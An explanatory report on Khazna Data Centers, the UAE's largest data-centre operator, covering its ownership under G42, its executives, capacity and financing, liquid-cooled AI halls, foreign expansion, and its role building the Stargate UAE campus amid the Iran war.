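# Khazna Data Centers: its leadership and its part in the UAE's AI computing buildout

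## What is Khazna, and who owns it?

Khazna Data Centers is the largest data-centre operator in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It builds large buildings, supplies them with electricity and cooling, and rents them to companies that install their own computers inside. G42, an artificial-intelligence group in Abu Dhabi, owns most of Khazna, and Hassan Alnaqbi has been its chief executive since 2014. Khazna is now building Stargate UAE, a cluster of AI computers in Abu Dhabi meant for OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT.

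The industry measures a data centre by the electrical power its computers can draw, in megawatts (MW). A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Barakat (2025), an analyst at S&P Global, counted 25 Khazna facilities with over 360 MW in total in October 2025. Khazna had claimed 30 operating sites that spring, according to Data Center Dynamics, so the number of sites is somewhat uncertain and capacity is the better guide to the company's size. Khazna puts its share of the UAE market at about 73%, according to a company statement cited in EnterpriseAM's *Khazna Data Centers lines up USD 2.6 bn facility*. G42 plans to build much more. Stargate UAE is to have 1 GW, and the campus around it 5 GW, according to a G42 release in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. Stargate alone would have nearly three times the capacity Khazna was running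 in October 2025.

A landlord matters to advanced AI mostly because of heat and electricity. A large AI model runs on thousands of specialised chips, which sit in metal cabinets called racks, and nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat. The chips can't run, whoever owns them, unless someone brings that much power to one place and carries the heat away.

The power needed per rack has also risen sharply, judging by Khazna's own buildings. The standard unit in Khazna Data Centers' *Our Solutions* starts at 1.5 MW for about 500 racks, or 3 kilowatts (kW) a rack. AUH6, which Khazna opened in Abu Dhabi in February 2024, can take 17.5 kW a rack, though Barakat put the average across Khazna's Abu Dhabi sites at roughly 8. Racks full of current AI chips need several times more again, so older halls can't take them without changes. This makes the chip maker's approval of a building valuable.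 Khazna announced a partnership with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, in June 2025, and according to Ahmed, in *Playing The Long Game*, the core of the deal was the certification of Khazna's next data-centre design.

### How the wholesale model works

Khazna is a data centre wholesaler, which means it leases whole rooms and buildings rather than the one or two racks that many customers rent from retail providers. Its smallest listed unit is a suite of 750 kW and 600 square metres. The next size up is a separate building with its own offices and car park, which Khazna calls a "pod". The largest is hyperscale, meaning sites of tens or hundreds of megawatts that serve the largest cloud and AI companies.

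The arrangement goes roughly like this:

1. Khazna secures a site. In the early years Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi state investor that funded the company, held the land as well. The Abu Dhabi sites stand in zones that the government has designated for digital business, among them Masdar City and Zayed Military City.
2. Khazna pays for the building, partly with borrowed money. In 2025 Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and First Abu Dhabi Bank agreed to lend it $2.62 billion for up to ten years. MEED's *Khazna secures $2.62bn for UAE data centre projects* lists what the loan is for: two data centres in Abu Dhabi, one in Dubai and one in the northern emirate of Ajman.
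3. The local utility supplies the electricity. (At AUH6, solar power covers 7.2 MW of it.) Khazna protects that supply against interruption, adds cooling, and delivers both to the edge of the "whitespace", the empty floor where the computers will stand.
4. The tenant brings the chips, servers and software, and decides who may enter the room. Khazna guards the perimeter of the site and looks after the electrical and cooling machinery.
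5. The tenant pays Khazna rent for its block of space and power. On top of the rent comes a utility bill for the electricity that the tenant actually used.

The tenant may then resell what it has rented. Equinix, an American data-centre company, leases space from Khazna in Dubai and Abu Dhabi. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* also expects American customers to use and resell computing power from a G42 facility. A chatbot user could easily be three contracts away from Khazna, because the user pays an AI company, which pays a cloud company, which pays Khazna.

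Khazna has a lot of say over when a hall opens and how much power it gets, but very little over what happens inside. It promises tenants of its pods "total segregation from Khazna and other clients". Khazna bears the financial risk of an empty hall, because it still owes the banks, while the tenant takes the loss if a generation of chips goes out of date early.

Khazna leases data center space only wholesale. Barakat lists this as a weakness because a competitor that also offered retail space could attract a wider range of customers. The nearest rival, Gulf Data Hub in Dubai, also works mainly in wholesale. In January 2025 it signed a partnership with the American investment firm KKR, and the two committed more than $5 billion to expansion across the Gulf.

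### From Mubadala to G42

Khazna began in 2012 with money from Mubadala, its majority shareholder. By 2020 the telecoms company du owned 26%. That September, du agreed to sell its stake for 800 million dirhams (about $218 million) to Technology Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi firm that would then own all of Khazna, as Gulf News reported in *Dubai's du to get Dh800m from selling 26% in Khazna Data Centre*. Technology Holding was presumably a Mubadala vehicle, because within weeks Mubadala was transferring all of Khazna.

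On 2 November 2020 G42 announced that it was acquiring Khazna and Injazat, a cloud and cybersecurity business, and that Mubadala would become a minority shareholder in G42 as a result. Mubadala did not disclose the size of its new stake. G42 was two years old at the time. Its executives said that the company was privately owned but declined to say by whom, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala takes stake in local AI company G42*. Khazna was still small. Data Centre Magazine's *Company profile Khazna Data Centres* describes three sites in Dubai and Abu Dhabi with a combined 40 MW.

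Most of Khazna's early growth came through a merger. On 20 October 2021, G42 and Etisalat, the telecoms group now called e&, signed an agreement to combine their twelve UAE data centres in one company under Khazna's name. G42 would own 60% of the company and Etisalat 40%, according to *Etisalat Group and G42 join forces to establish UAE’s largest data center* (Khazna Data Centers, 2021). Etisalat received its shares in exchange for its UAE data centres, Aletihad reported from a later stock-market disclosure. When the deal closed in 2022, Khazna was running the twelve sites and had thirteen more under construction, Zawya reported. It passed its target of 300 MW by the end of 2023, according to MEED.

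e& kept the stake for less than three years. On 25 February 2025 it told the Abu Dhabi stock exchange that it would sell all 40% to G42 for 8 billion dirhams, or $2.2 billion. Kumar (2025), in *UAE telco e& earns $1bn from Khazna stake sale*, gives e&'s gain as 5.1 billion dirhams before a federal royalty and tax, and says that e& meant to pay down debt with the proceeds. It did not leave the buildings, though. e& remains one of Khazna's major tenants.

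As e& exited, Khazna Data Centers (2025) welcomed MGX and Silver Lake as minority shareholders on 26 March 2025. MGX is an AI investment firm that the Abu Dhabi government set up in 2024, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. Silver Lake is an American private-equity firm that specialises in technology.

The size of each new investor's stake in Khazna is not public. Data Center Dynamics called the stakes undisclosed at the time, and Silver Lake's *Khazna Data Centers*, a page in its list of current investments, gives a starting year (2025) but no percentage. According to Khazna's statement, G42 has a majority, so the two newcomers together hold less than half. G42 already held 60% when it bought e&'s 40%, and it may have kept some of what it bought, so the newcomers' combined stake is not necessarily 40%.

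### What the price implies

If 40% of Khazna cost $2.2 billion, the whole company was worth $5.5 billion. This estimate is useful but leaves out several things.

The biggest omission is debt. A share price values what remains after lenders are repaid, so Khazna's buildings and leases together were worth $5.5 billion plus its debt, minus its cash. The figure also excludes the $2.62 billion bank loan, which came later in 2025, and the UAE–US AI campus, which the two governments announced in May 2025, three months after the sale.

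The price may also reflect the positions of the buyer and seller. G42 already controlled Khazna, so it had no reason to pay extra for control, as an outsider bidding for the whole company probably would. e& was staying on as a tenant, so its lease terms could have been part of the deal. The price that MGX and Silver Lake paid would be a useful comparison, but they have not published it.

There is an older reading to compare. The du sale of 2020 implies 800 million ÷ 0.26, or about 3.1 billion dirhams for the whole of Khazna, roughly $840 million. By that measure Khazna's value multiplied about six and a half times in four and a half years. Its capacity grew faster, from 40 MW to more than 300. Khazna in 2025 was therefore worth more because there was much more of it, and the value of each megawatt had, if anything, gone down. (The comparison is rough. The du price also covered du's loans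 to the company, which inflates the 2020 figure, and some of the 2025 price must have been for sites still under construction.)

### The people above Khazna

Khazna does not appear to publish its directors' names or to have named a chairman. Finding out who controls it requires looking at its parent company, G42.

Peng Xiao is G42's group chief executive and already held that post when G42 bought Khazna. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the UAE's president. Press accounts also describe Sheikh Tahnoun as G42's controlling shareholder. He is Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi and the UAE's national security adviser, and he chairs the council that oversees AI policy in Abu Dhabi, as The National reported in *President Sheikh Mohamed reconstitutes Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2025). He also chairs MGX.

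The rest of G42's board draws heavily on its investors. At the year-end meeting for 2025 the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* listed seven people, and four of them connect G42 to another investor:

| Investor | Stake in Khazna | Stake in G42 | Its link to G42's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Minority, size undisclosed | None announced | Sheikh Tahnoun, chairman of both |
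| Silver Lake | Minority, size undisclosed | Minority, since 2021 | Egon Durban, co-chief executive of Silver Lake |
| Mubadala | None directly since 2020 | Minority, since 2020 | Khaldoon Al Mubarak, chief executive of Mubadala |
| Microsoft | None announced | Minority, since 2024 | Brad Smith, president of Microsoft |

The other three are Peng Xiao, the lawyer Martin Edelman and Jassem Al Zaabi, who chaired Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance when Silver Lake (2021) announced its investment in G42. Al Mubarak is also vice-chairman of MGX, a link that doesn't run through G42.

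Until the 2025 sale, G42's one large partner in Khazna was e&, a listed telecoms company with a 40% stake and its own shareholders to answer to. Now one of the two minority shareholders has the same chairman as G42, and the other, Silver Lake, owns part of G42 and sits on its board. It is not known whether e& ever used its stake to resist G42. The agreement between the current shareholders is private, so Silver Lake may have rights that are not publicly known. Still, it is hard to identify a current shareholder whose interests are clearly separate from G42's.

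Some of Khazna's customers and lenders have ties to its owners. MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, its fifth follow-on investment in the company, according to Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026). MGX therefore owns part of both Khazna and OpenAI, a future Khazna tenant. First Abu Dhabi Bank, one of the two lenders behind the $2.62 billion loan, belongs to the portfolio that Sheikh Tahnoun oversees, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?*. These ties aren't evidence of a bad deal. They probably make large projects quicker to finance, since the borrower, the bank and the investor are all connected to Sheikh Tahnoun. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a given rent or interest rate is what unrelated parties would have agreed.

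Khazna's shareholders seem to have stayed the same through 2026, but G42's ownership may change. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority of the group to American companies, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. G42 declined to comment and had made no final decision. The motive is access to chips. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* explains that G42's permission to receive advanced American chips without a licence expires on 6 April 2027 unless the US government extends it. Such a sale would put American owners at the top of Khazna's chain of control without changing Khazna's direct shareholders.

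## Who runs Khazna, and what have they built?

Hassan Alnaqbi has run Khazna since before it opened its first data centre, through every change of owner. He came from the telecoms company du, where he was last senior director of business support for its broadcasting unit and its data-centre business, datamena. He had also held posts at TECOM, a Dubai developer of business parks, and served in the UAE armed forces, according to Khazna's announcement of his appointment. He has a degree in engineering management and a higher diploma in computer engineering. Khazna's biography of him, *Hassan Alnaqbi*, gives 2014 as the year he joined. He was still chief executive in February 2026, according to Aletihad's *Khazna launches Khazna NexOps to enhance data centre operations* (2026).

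Khazna was much smaller when Alnaqbi joined. Its two sites, in Masdar City in Abu Dhabi and Meydan in Dubai, had a planned combined capacity of 18 MW. Alnaqbi told Data Center Dynamics in 2024 that Khazna started with 13 customers, all government bodies or telecoms operators, and that growth was "very, very slow". The government customers had critical data and wanted space they didn't have to share, so Khazna became a wholesaler. Foreign cloud companies began to arrive in 2017, and Khazna changed its designs to suit them. It started signing global customers in 2019. Alnaqbi also described Etisalat as Khazna's main competitor in those years, so the 2021 merger removed its chief rival.

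By 2024 he was worried that excitement about AI would pull his staff away from the cloud customers who still made up the company's ordinary business, so he set up separate design, project-management and delivery teams for AI.

### The executive team

Khazna's website lists four senior leaders: Alnaqbi, Fatma Ashkanani, Fabio Cattaneo and Tinboat Arslanouk. Company statements and press reports from 2025 and 2026 name four more.

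| Executive | Post | Responsible for |
|---|---|---|
| Hassan Alnaqbi | Chief executive | The whole company |
| Fatma Ashkanani | Chief people and culture officer | Staff |
| Fabio Cattaneo | Chief financial officer | Finance |
| Tinboat Arslanouk | Chief business officer, international | Business outside the UAE |
| Abdulmajeed Harmoodi | Chief technology officer | Technology |
| Johan Nilerud | Chief strategy officer | Strategy |
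| Bart Holsters | Managing director, NexOps | Daily running of the data centres |
| Mohammed Bin Hassan | Country head, Saudi Arabia | The Dammam site and Saudi clients |

Ashkanani joined from Mubadala in 2016, according to *Fatma Ashkanani*, an older Khazna biography that gives her title as chief corporate officer. Khazna appointed Bin Hassan, the newest of the eight, in December 2025. He had worked on technology strategy in Saudi Arabia for two decades, including time as chief digital officer at a company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund.

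Holsters runs operations, the part of the company that has changed most. Khazna used to pay outside contractors to operate its buildings. In February 2026 it launched NexOps, an in-house operations unit that covers more than 30 data centres and had grown from 20 people to more than 230 in under a year. The change makes sense because a wholesale landlord sells little besides uninterrupted power and cooling, and a contractor's mistake damages Khazna's reputation. NexOps assigns critical maintenance only to people who have passed the relevant training. It is also installing software from Presight, an AI company in the G42 group, to predict equipment faults.

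A team of 230 across 30 sites averages fewer than eight people per site. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five, so contractors presumably still do some of the work. Khazna reports that lost-time injuries have fallen to zero and that energy efficiency has improved by about 2.3%. Aletihad's list of results doesn't include the number of outages, which is probably what a tenant would most like to know.

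### How much capacity is running

Khazna sometimes includes unfinished buildings in its capacity figures. In October 2025 Harmoodi gave a total of about 650 MW, which Zawya reported as operational in *Khazna Data Centres hits 650MW operational capacity in UAE*. But Harmoodi said that about 250 MW was running in Dubai and Abu Dhabi and another 400 MW was under construction. Two months later a company statement carried by Zawya described "30 live data centers" with almost 650 MW. Khazna can't plausibly have finished 400 MW in two months, so Harmoodi's breakdown is the better guide.

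Barakat's count of more than 360 MW in operation that same month is harder to explain. She may have included halls that Khazna had finished or leased but not yet handed over. Alnaqbi drew this distinction in 2024, when he said that Khazna had contracts for more than 300 MW but only about 175 MW active and in clients' hands. The 300 MW milestone of 2023 was therefore probably a figure for contracts. He expected to hand over the rest within 18 months, or by about the end of 2025. Khazna met that schedule by Barakat's count but was running late by Harmoodi's.

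The table gives the last reported status of each project. The rows don't add up to a total, because some of them may overlap.

| Project | Capacity | Status | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing sites, Dubai and Abu Dhabi | 250 to 360 MW | Operating, October 2025 | – |
| QAJ1, Ajman | 100 MW | Under construction | First phase December 2026 |
| AUH8, Masdar City, and AUH4, Mafraq | 60 MW together | Under construction | August and December 2026 |
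| Other sites in Harmoodi's 400 MW | About 240 MW | Under construction | Not itemised |
| Expansion for Microsoft, UAE | 200 MW | Announced November 2025 | From late 2026 |
| Dammam, Saudi Arabia | Up to 200 MW | Land bought | No date given |
| Ferrera Erbognone, Italy | 500 MW | Preliminary agreement | No date given |
| Ankara, Türkiye | Up to 100 MW | Site secured | In phases |
| Cairo, Egypt | 25 MW at first | Announced 2023 | 2026 |

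Khazna's market share depends on the same definitions. EnterpriseAM put it at about 71% of the UAE's existing data-centre capacity in December 2025, compared with 73% in the company's own statement that September. The 71% figure implies a national total of about 510 MW if Khazna's capacity is counted as 360 MW, or about 350 MW if it is counted as 250 MW. Without a published national total, we can't tell from the two-point difference whether Khazna is losing market share.

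### Ajman and liquid cooling

The Ajman building, QAJ1, is the best test of how fast Khazna can build for AI. Alnaqbi launched the project on 16 October 2024 at GITEX, Dubai's annual technology fair. It is to have 20 halls of 5 MW each on a 100,000-square-metre site, powered mainly by Etihad Water and Electricity, the utility for the northern emirates. Alnaqbi (2025), in *Khazna Announces the UAE's First AI-Optimized Data Center*, promised it would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. According to MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects*, the steel frames were complete by April 2025, but the first phase was now due in December 2026, more than a year later than promised.

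The delay matters more because, as Alnaqbi told Newsweek, customers "need it now, maximum six months" (Tostevin, *Building AI’s Backbone in the Middle East*). Ajman's first phase will have taken at least 26 months from its announcement. Alnaqbi also called building Stargate UAE in record time his biggest challenge. Khazna's main remedy is modular construction, repeating one standard design so that crews can work faster and waste less material. It can also start building halls before a tenant is ready to move in, but it then risks paying for them while they stand empty.

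The cost of the Ajman data centre is also unclear. MEED's *Khazna announces first AI-enhanced data centre in UAE* (2024) put it at about 1 billion dirhams ($272 million), while Khazna called it a "multi-billion-dirham investment" in its announcement. The lower figure works out to $2.7 million per megawatt, compared with $10 million per megawatt for Khazna's planned 25 MW, $250 million site in Egypt. At the Egyptian rate, Ajman would cost about 3.7 billion dirhams, so the 1 billion probably covers only part of the project.

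Ajman differs from Khazna's older buildings mostly in how it gets rid of heat. AUH6 relies on air. Banks of fans push cool air past the racks, and enclosures keep the hot exhaust from mixing back in. In winter a spray of water helps to cool the air by evaporation. This works up to a point. Alnaqbi put AUH6 at around 50 to 60 kW per cabinet, enough for running finished AI models, and said that training new ones could need 100 to 150 kW. (Barakat's much lower 17.5 kW may be what every rack can draw at once, and Alnaqbi's figure the limit for a few.)

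A litre of water can absorb more than three thousand times as much heat as a litre of air for the same rise in temperature, so dense racks need liquid cooling. Khazna's Ajman site will use "liquid-to-liquid" cooling, according to Economy Middle East's *Interview with Hassan Alnaqbi, Chief Executive Officer, Khazna Data Centers*. In a typical system, coolant flows through metal plates pressed against the chips and carries their heat out of the rack to a heat exchanger. There, a separate loop of water picks up the heat without touching the coolant and takes it to equipment outside, which releases it into the air. Keeping the liquids separate protects the very narrow channels next to the chips from dirt and pressure changes in the building's pipes. Fans still cool whatever the plates don't touch.

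Khazna calls Ajman the region's first AI data centre, which is true only in a narrow sense. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (2024) announced a hosting service with direct liquid cooling in a Khazna facility two months before the Ajman launch. Ajman's size is new, and so is Khazna's decision to design the whole building around AI.

In February 2026 the Uptime Institute, an American body that rates data centres for reliability, approved the design of Khazna's Ajman data centre at Tier III. Tier III means operators can service any single piece of power or cooling equipment without shutting down the computers. The approval covers only the drawings, and the institute inspects finished buildings separately. Of Khazna's 30 UAE sites, 22 had passed that inspection, according to Uptime Institute's *Khazna Awarded Uptime Tier III Certification of Design Documents for Ajman, UAE*.

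### Nvidia, Microsoft and the link with G42

The Nvidia certification of June 2025 also approves a design. It covers Blackwell, the family of AI chips that Nvidia was then selling, and Khazna will use the certified blueprints as its standard. According to G42's *Khazna Data Centers and NVIDIA Collaborate to Accelerate AI Infrastructure Development*, most new halls will have up to 50 MW, ten times as much as a hall at Ajman, and Khazna will group them into clusters of up to 250 MW. Many of them are planned for the UAE–US AI Campus. The certification should reassure tenants that the halls can power and cool Blackwell racks. It doesn't entitle anyone to buy the chips, and Nvidia's later designs may need more power per rack.

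A year earlier, Alnaqbi had predicted that the energy demands of AI would push customers away from relying on Nvidia. He mentioned AMD, Qualcomm and Cerebras, a G42-funded American maker of very large chips. He may still be right, but Khazna has made Nvidia's requirements its standard in the meantime. As a landlord, it has to build for the chips its tenants are ordering now.

Alnaqbi regards G42 as Khazna's main advantage over its competitors because G42 is one of the biggest users of data centres and brings in partners. The record mostly supports this view. On 5 November 2025, Microsoft, a G42 shareholder, and G42 announced that Khazna would deliver 200 MW of new capacity for Microsoft in the UAE. The first part was due to come online before the end of 2026, according to Aletihad's *Microsoft, G42 accelerate UAE’s digital future with major data centre expansion* (2025). OpenAI, the intended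 user of Stargate UAE, was also G42's partner before it was connected with Khazna's new buildings.

The timetable suggests that the 200 MW for Microsoft overlaps with the 400 MW Harmoodi had counted a month earlier. Khazna would have had less than 14 months to open the first halls. At the pace of its Ajman project, it must already have been building some of them when Microsoft made the announcement.

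Khazna's link to G42 also has drawbacks. A customer that competes with G42 might hesitate to rent from its subsidiary, although Alnaqbi told Ahmed that Khazna stays out of its tenants' business and doesn't "need to know the model being trained." Khazna is also close to the state. According to Data Center Dynamics, members of Khazna's board sit on the technology council that the UAE's president set up. Barakat warns that Khazna's heavy reliance on one country exposes it to changes in government policy there.

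### Paying for another gigawatt

In October 2025, Khazna announced that it would add more than 1 GW by 2030, with over 400 MW of it abroad. Nilerud, the strategy chief, linked the plan to customer demand (Dayanand, *Khazna to add 1 GW data centre capacity across key markets*). That leaves roughly 600 MW for the UAE, less than the capacity of Stargate UAE alone. The plan seems either to leave out much of Stargate or to assume that Khazna will finish only part of it by 2030.

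Cattaneo's department had arranged the $2.62 billion bank loan a month earlier. At the Egyptian site's cost of $10 million per megawatt, the loan would pay for about 260 MW, which is probably enough for the four UAE projects it is meant to support. Three of them, AUH4, AUH8 and Ajman, total 160 MW. The fourth is a $408 million building in Dubai Production City, and MEED reported that Khazna was still comparing bids for it in September 2025. But a full gigawatt would cost about $10 billion at the same rate, so Khazna will need several more loans of this size, or money from its shareholders and tenants.

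Alnaqbi doesn't see this as a gamble. He told Ahmed that AI data centres are "cash-generative infrastructure assets" that banks will lend against. This is true of a building with a long lease to a company like Microsoft, but less obviously true of one that Khazna starts before it has a tenant.

### Energy and backup power

Alnaqbi expects power, not money, to run short. He told Data Center Dynamics that power would become "the number one constraint" on everything the industry does, and said G42 expected AI to need about 500 GW over ten years. Customers also press him about where the power comes from. "Clients are now demanding a sustainability roadmap," he said in The Circuit's *Khazna harnesses renewable energy for Mideast data centers*.

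Khazna's most concrete response has been to change the fuel in its backup generators, which take over when the grid fails. In October 2023 it announced a complete switch from diesel to biofuel, though the generators are still diesel engines. They run for only a few hours in a normal year, so the switch does little to reduce a site's total emissions.

Khazna has achieved less with its energy supply, nearly all of which comes from the grid. The solar plant at AUH6 has a peak output of about 7 MW, and the building is to draw around 32 MW. Solar panels in the Gulf average perhaps a quarter of their peak output over day and night, so the plant would meet only 5 or 6% of the building's needs. The rest is as clean as the national supply. Arslanouk told Computer Weekly, in *Khazna leads UAE’s global AI push with massive datacentre expansion*, that more than 40% of the UAE's electricity was already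 carbon-free, thanks largely to nuclear power, and that the remainder came mainly from natural gas.

Khazna has more control over how much electricity it wastes. The industry measures this by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total electricity a site uses divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. Alnaqbi gives Khazna's average as 1.4, so for every 10 MW of computing the company uses another 4 MW, mostly for cooling. He is proud of the figure, which is reasonable given the climate. At Ajman's full load, 40 MW would still not reach tenants' computers, more than twice the capacity Khazna planned to offer when he joined.

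### Expansion abroad

Khazna has so far grown mainly in the UAE, although in 2024 Alnaqbi thought it had nearly filled that market. He said further growth there would be "very minimal", so the company had to become a regional operator. The campus announced in May 2025 instead made the UAE the site of Khazna's largest projects by far, and all the capacity Harmoodi counted as running that October was in Dubai or Abu Dhabi.

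The foreign plans have moved at very different speeds:

- **Egypt** is the oldest. Khazna announced the country's first hyperscale data centre in 2023 with Benya Group, a Cairo technology company. Barakat places it in Maadi Technology Park, but EnterpriseAM reported in December 2025 that Khazna was still "closing in on the location", with completion supposedly due in 2026.
- **Türkiye** followed on 30 April 2025, when Khazna had secured a plot in an industrial zone near Ankara. It meant to choose a main contractor by the middle of that year, according to EnterpriseAM's *Khazna to build 100 MW data center in Türkiye*. In October, though, Arslanouk was still speaking of "exploring opportunities" there.
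- **Italy** is the largest. In July 2025 Khazna and the energy company Eni signed preliminary terms for a joint venture to build 500 MW in Lombardy, as a first step towards 1 GW in the country. Harmoodi described the work that autumn as design.
- **Saudi Arabia** is probably the furthest along. Khazna has bought 225,000 square metres in Dammam, and both Harmoodi and Arslanouk said in October 2025 that work had started in the country. EnterpriseAM reports that the company wants at least a quarter of the Saudi market.

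These four total 825 MW, about twice the roughly 400 MW that Khazna expects to add abroad by 2030, so it evidently doesn't expect to finish everything it has announced by then. Arslanouk gave one reason when he told Computer Weekly that energy limits or local regulations can rule out an otherwise promising market.

Diplomacy strongly influences where Khazna expands. Alnaqbi said that when UAE ministers sign cooperation agreements with other governments, data centres are often on the list and "our name is always put there". In Italy, for example, the letter of intent for 1 GW dates from a state visit by the UAE's president in February 2025. Such introductions can bring land and permits sooner than a private developer could get them. But they don't supply tenants, and a government may want a site that few cloud companies need.

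## What is Khazna's part in the UAE–US AI campus, and how far has it got?

Khazna is designing and building the UAE–US AI Campus, a planned 5 GW group of data centres in Abu Dhabi, and will be the landlord of what it builds there. In September 2026 it expected to deliver the first 200 MW before the end of the year. By early December there was no clear public confirmation that this capacity was running. Most of the other 4.8 GW is still only planned, and the war with Iran may have changed where much of it will be built.

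### The announcement and the partners

The UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, and Donald Trump attended the unveiling of the campus on 15 May 2025. The campus was to cover 10 square miles (26 square kilometres) and include a science park, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 would build it and operate it with several American companies. The two governments reserved the computing power for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, so Khazna can't lease the halls to whoever pays most.

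The intended users are spread much more widely. Nearly half the world's people live within 3,200 km of the UAE, and a signal in optical fibre covers that distance in about 16 milliseconds. American cloud companies could therefore serve customers in India or East Africa from Abu Dhabi without a noticeable delay.

Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of the campus. Khazna is building it in five stages, the first of which is 200 MW. (Officials and newspapers use "first phase" for both the gigawatt and the 200 MW, which makes some reports of progress sound more impressive than they are.) The partners divide the work like this:

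| Company | Part in Stargate UAE |
|---|---|
| G42 | Leads the project and the investment in it |
| Khazna | Designs and builds the data centres |
| OpenAI and Oracle | Operate the computers |
| Nvidia | Supplies the AI chips |
| Cisco | Supplies networking and security equipment |
| SoftBank | Partner, with no detailed role made public |

Digitimes reported in March 2026 that OpenAI and Oracle, an American software and cloud company, should eventually operate about 1 GW of chips at the site. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, is their partner in the original Stargate venture, which builds data centres in the United States.

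The gigawatt will cost $30 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). It isn't clear how the partners will split the cost, but Khazna's part of the work is probably the smaller one. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, cites estimates that IT equipment accounts for 70 to 80% of the capital cost of an AI data centre. If the $30 billion includes the chips, the buildings, power equipment and cooling would cost between $6 billion and $9 billion. That is $6 million to $9 million per megawatt, not far from the $10 million per megawatt Khazna plans to spend in Egypt. The total is also at least twice the bank loan that Khazna arranged in 2025 for other sites.

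OpenAI may not be the only large user of the campus. In October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks about it with Google, Microsoft and the chip companies AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). Khazna has good reason to want other large users. OpenAI has since pulled back from other Stargate sites abroad, and the campus has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase, according to Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (Bloomberg, 4 September 2026). OpenAI told Bloomberg it was still making good progress in the UAE.

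### Building the first 200 MW

G42 gave its first detailed account of the construction in October 2025. Khazna was using a "design-to-build" approach, in which the stages of a project overlap. Crews were well into building the main structure while engineers were still finalising the mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems, and factories had started making the modular parts, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). Overlapping the stages saves time, but a late design change can mean redoing finished work.

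Khazna had also bought all the equipment with long delivery times, and some of it had arrived. Buying early was probably the most useful thing it did all year. Large transformers, which reduce the voltage of grid power, now take more than two years on average to arrive in North America. The war also disrupted shipping through the UAE's own ports a few months later, so ordering in the spring of 2026 would have left Khazna much worse off.

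Alnaqbi said at GITEX that Khazna would build "the first operational campus" over the next 18 to 24 months and the entire cluster within three years, or by about October 2028. G42 was more cautious in its statement. Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE* reports that only the first 200 MW had a date, 2026, and that neither the rest of Stargate UAE nor the wider campus had a confirmed completion date. The three-year figure is better read as Alnaqbi's target than as a commitment by the group.

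Khaldoon Al Mubarak of Mubadala gave the most precise date, saying in December 2025 that the 200 MW would be ready "at some point in the third quarter" of 2026. Kamel (2025) reports in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* that more than 5,000 people were working on the site and had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete. Kamel gives the campus area as 19.2 square kilometres, about a quarter less than the official 10 square miles.

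That target slipped. By June 2026 the first phase was due "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In September Khazna told Fattah and colleagues that it "remains on track" to deliver the 200 MW in the fourth quarter, about three months later than Al Mubarak's date.

The reports from the last weeks of the period still put the opening in the future:

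- On 26 October the 200 MW was "expected to operate in 2026", according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).
- On 17 November a company press release in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) had it "supposed to be live this year". This is a weak source, but it fits the others.
- On 7 December Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, described data-centre campuses as something the UAE was still working on, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تعمل على تطوير شبكات للذكاء الاصطناعي تمتد إلى الهند* (2026).

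Khazna may well have finished some halls by then without announcing it. It is also building a separate 200 MW project for Microsoft, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026), so an announcement that "200 MW" has opened could refer to either project.

A delivered hall also can't be used for computing until OpenAI and Oracle install their machines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW data centre takes about a year to reach full capacity after it starts operating. At that pace, the 200 MW would reach full capacity in late 2027 at the earliest, assuming US export rules allow enough chips through.

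Even with the delay, the schedule is fast. Delivery by the end of December 2026 would come less than 20 months after the announcement, compared with at least 26 for the first phase of Khazna's Ajman project, which is at most half the size. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, took about 16 months from the start of construction to first operation. Khazna's build would be slower than it looks if work began before the announcement. In October 2025 Alnaqbi spoke of what the company had achieved "in just 12 months", which suggests that work began around October 2024, well before the two presidents unveiled the campus.

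The 200 MW would also increase Khazna's own operating capacity, which was between 250 and 360 MW in October 2025, by 55 to 80%.

### What the war changed

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli air strikes on Iran. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces, and in March it damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard described its target as "a major information-processing asset of the enemy". Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

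In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its supposed location on a map. Two people confirmed the location to Reuters. Khazna is building the site near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. That location is now a risk, though it may have looked like an advantage in 2025.

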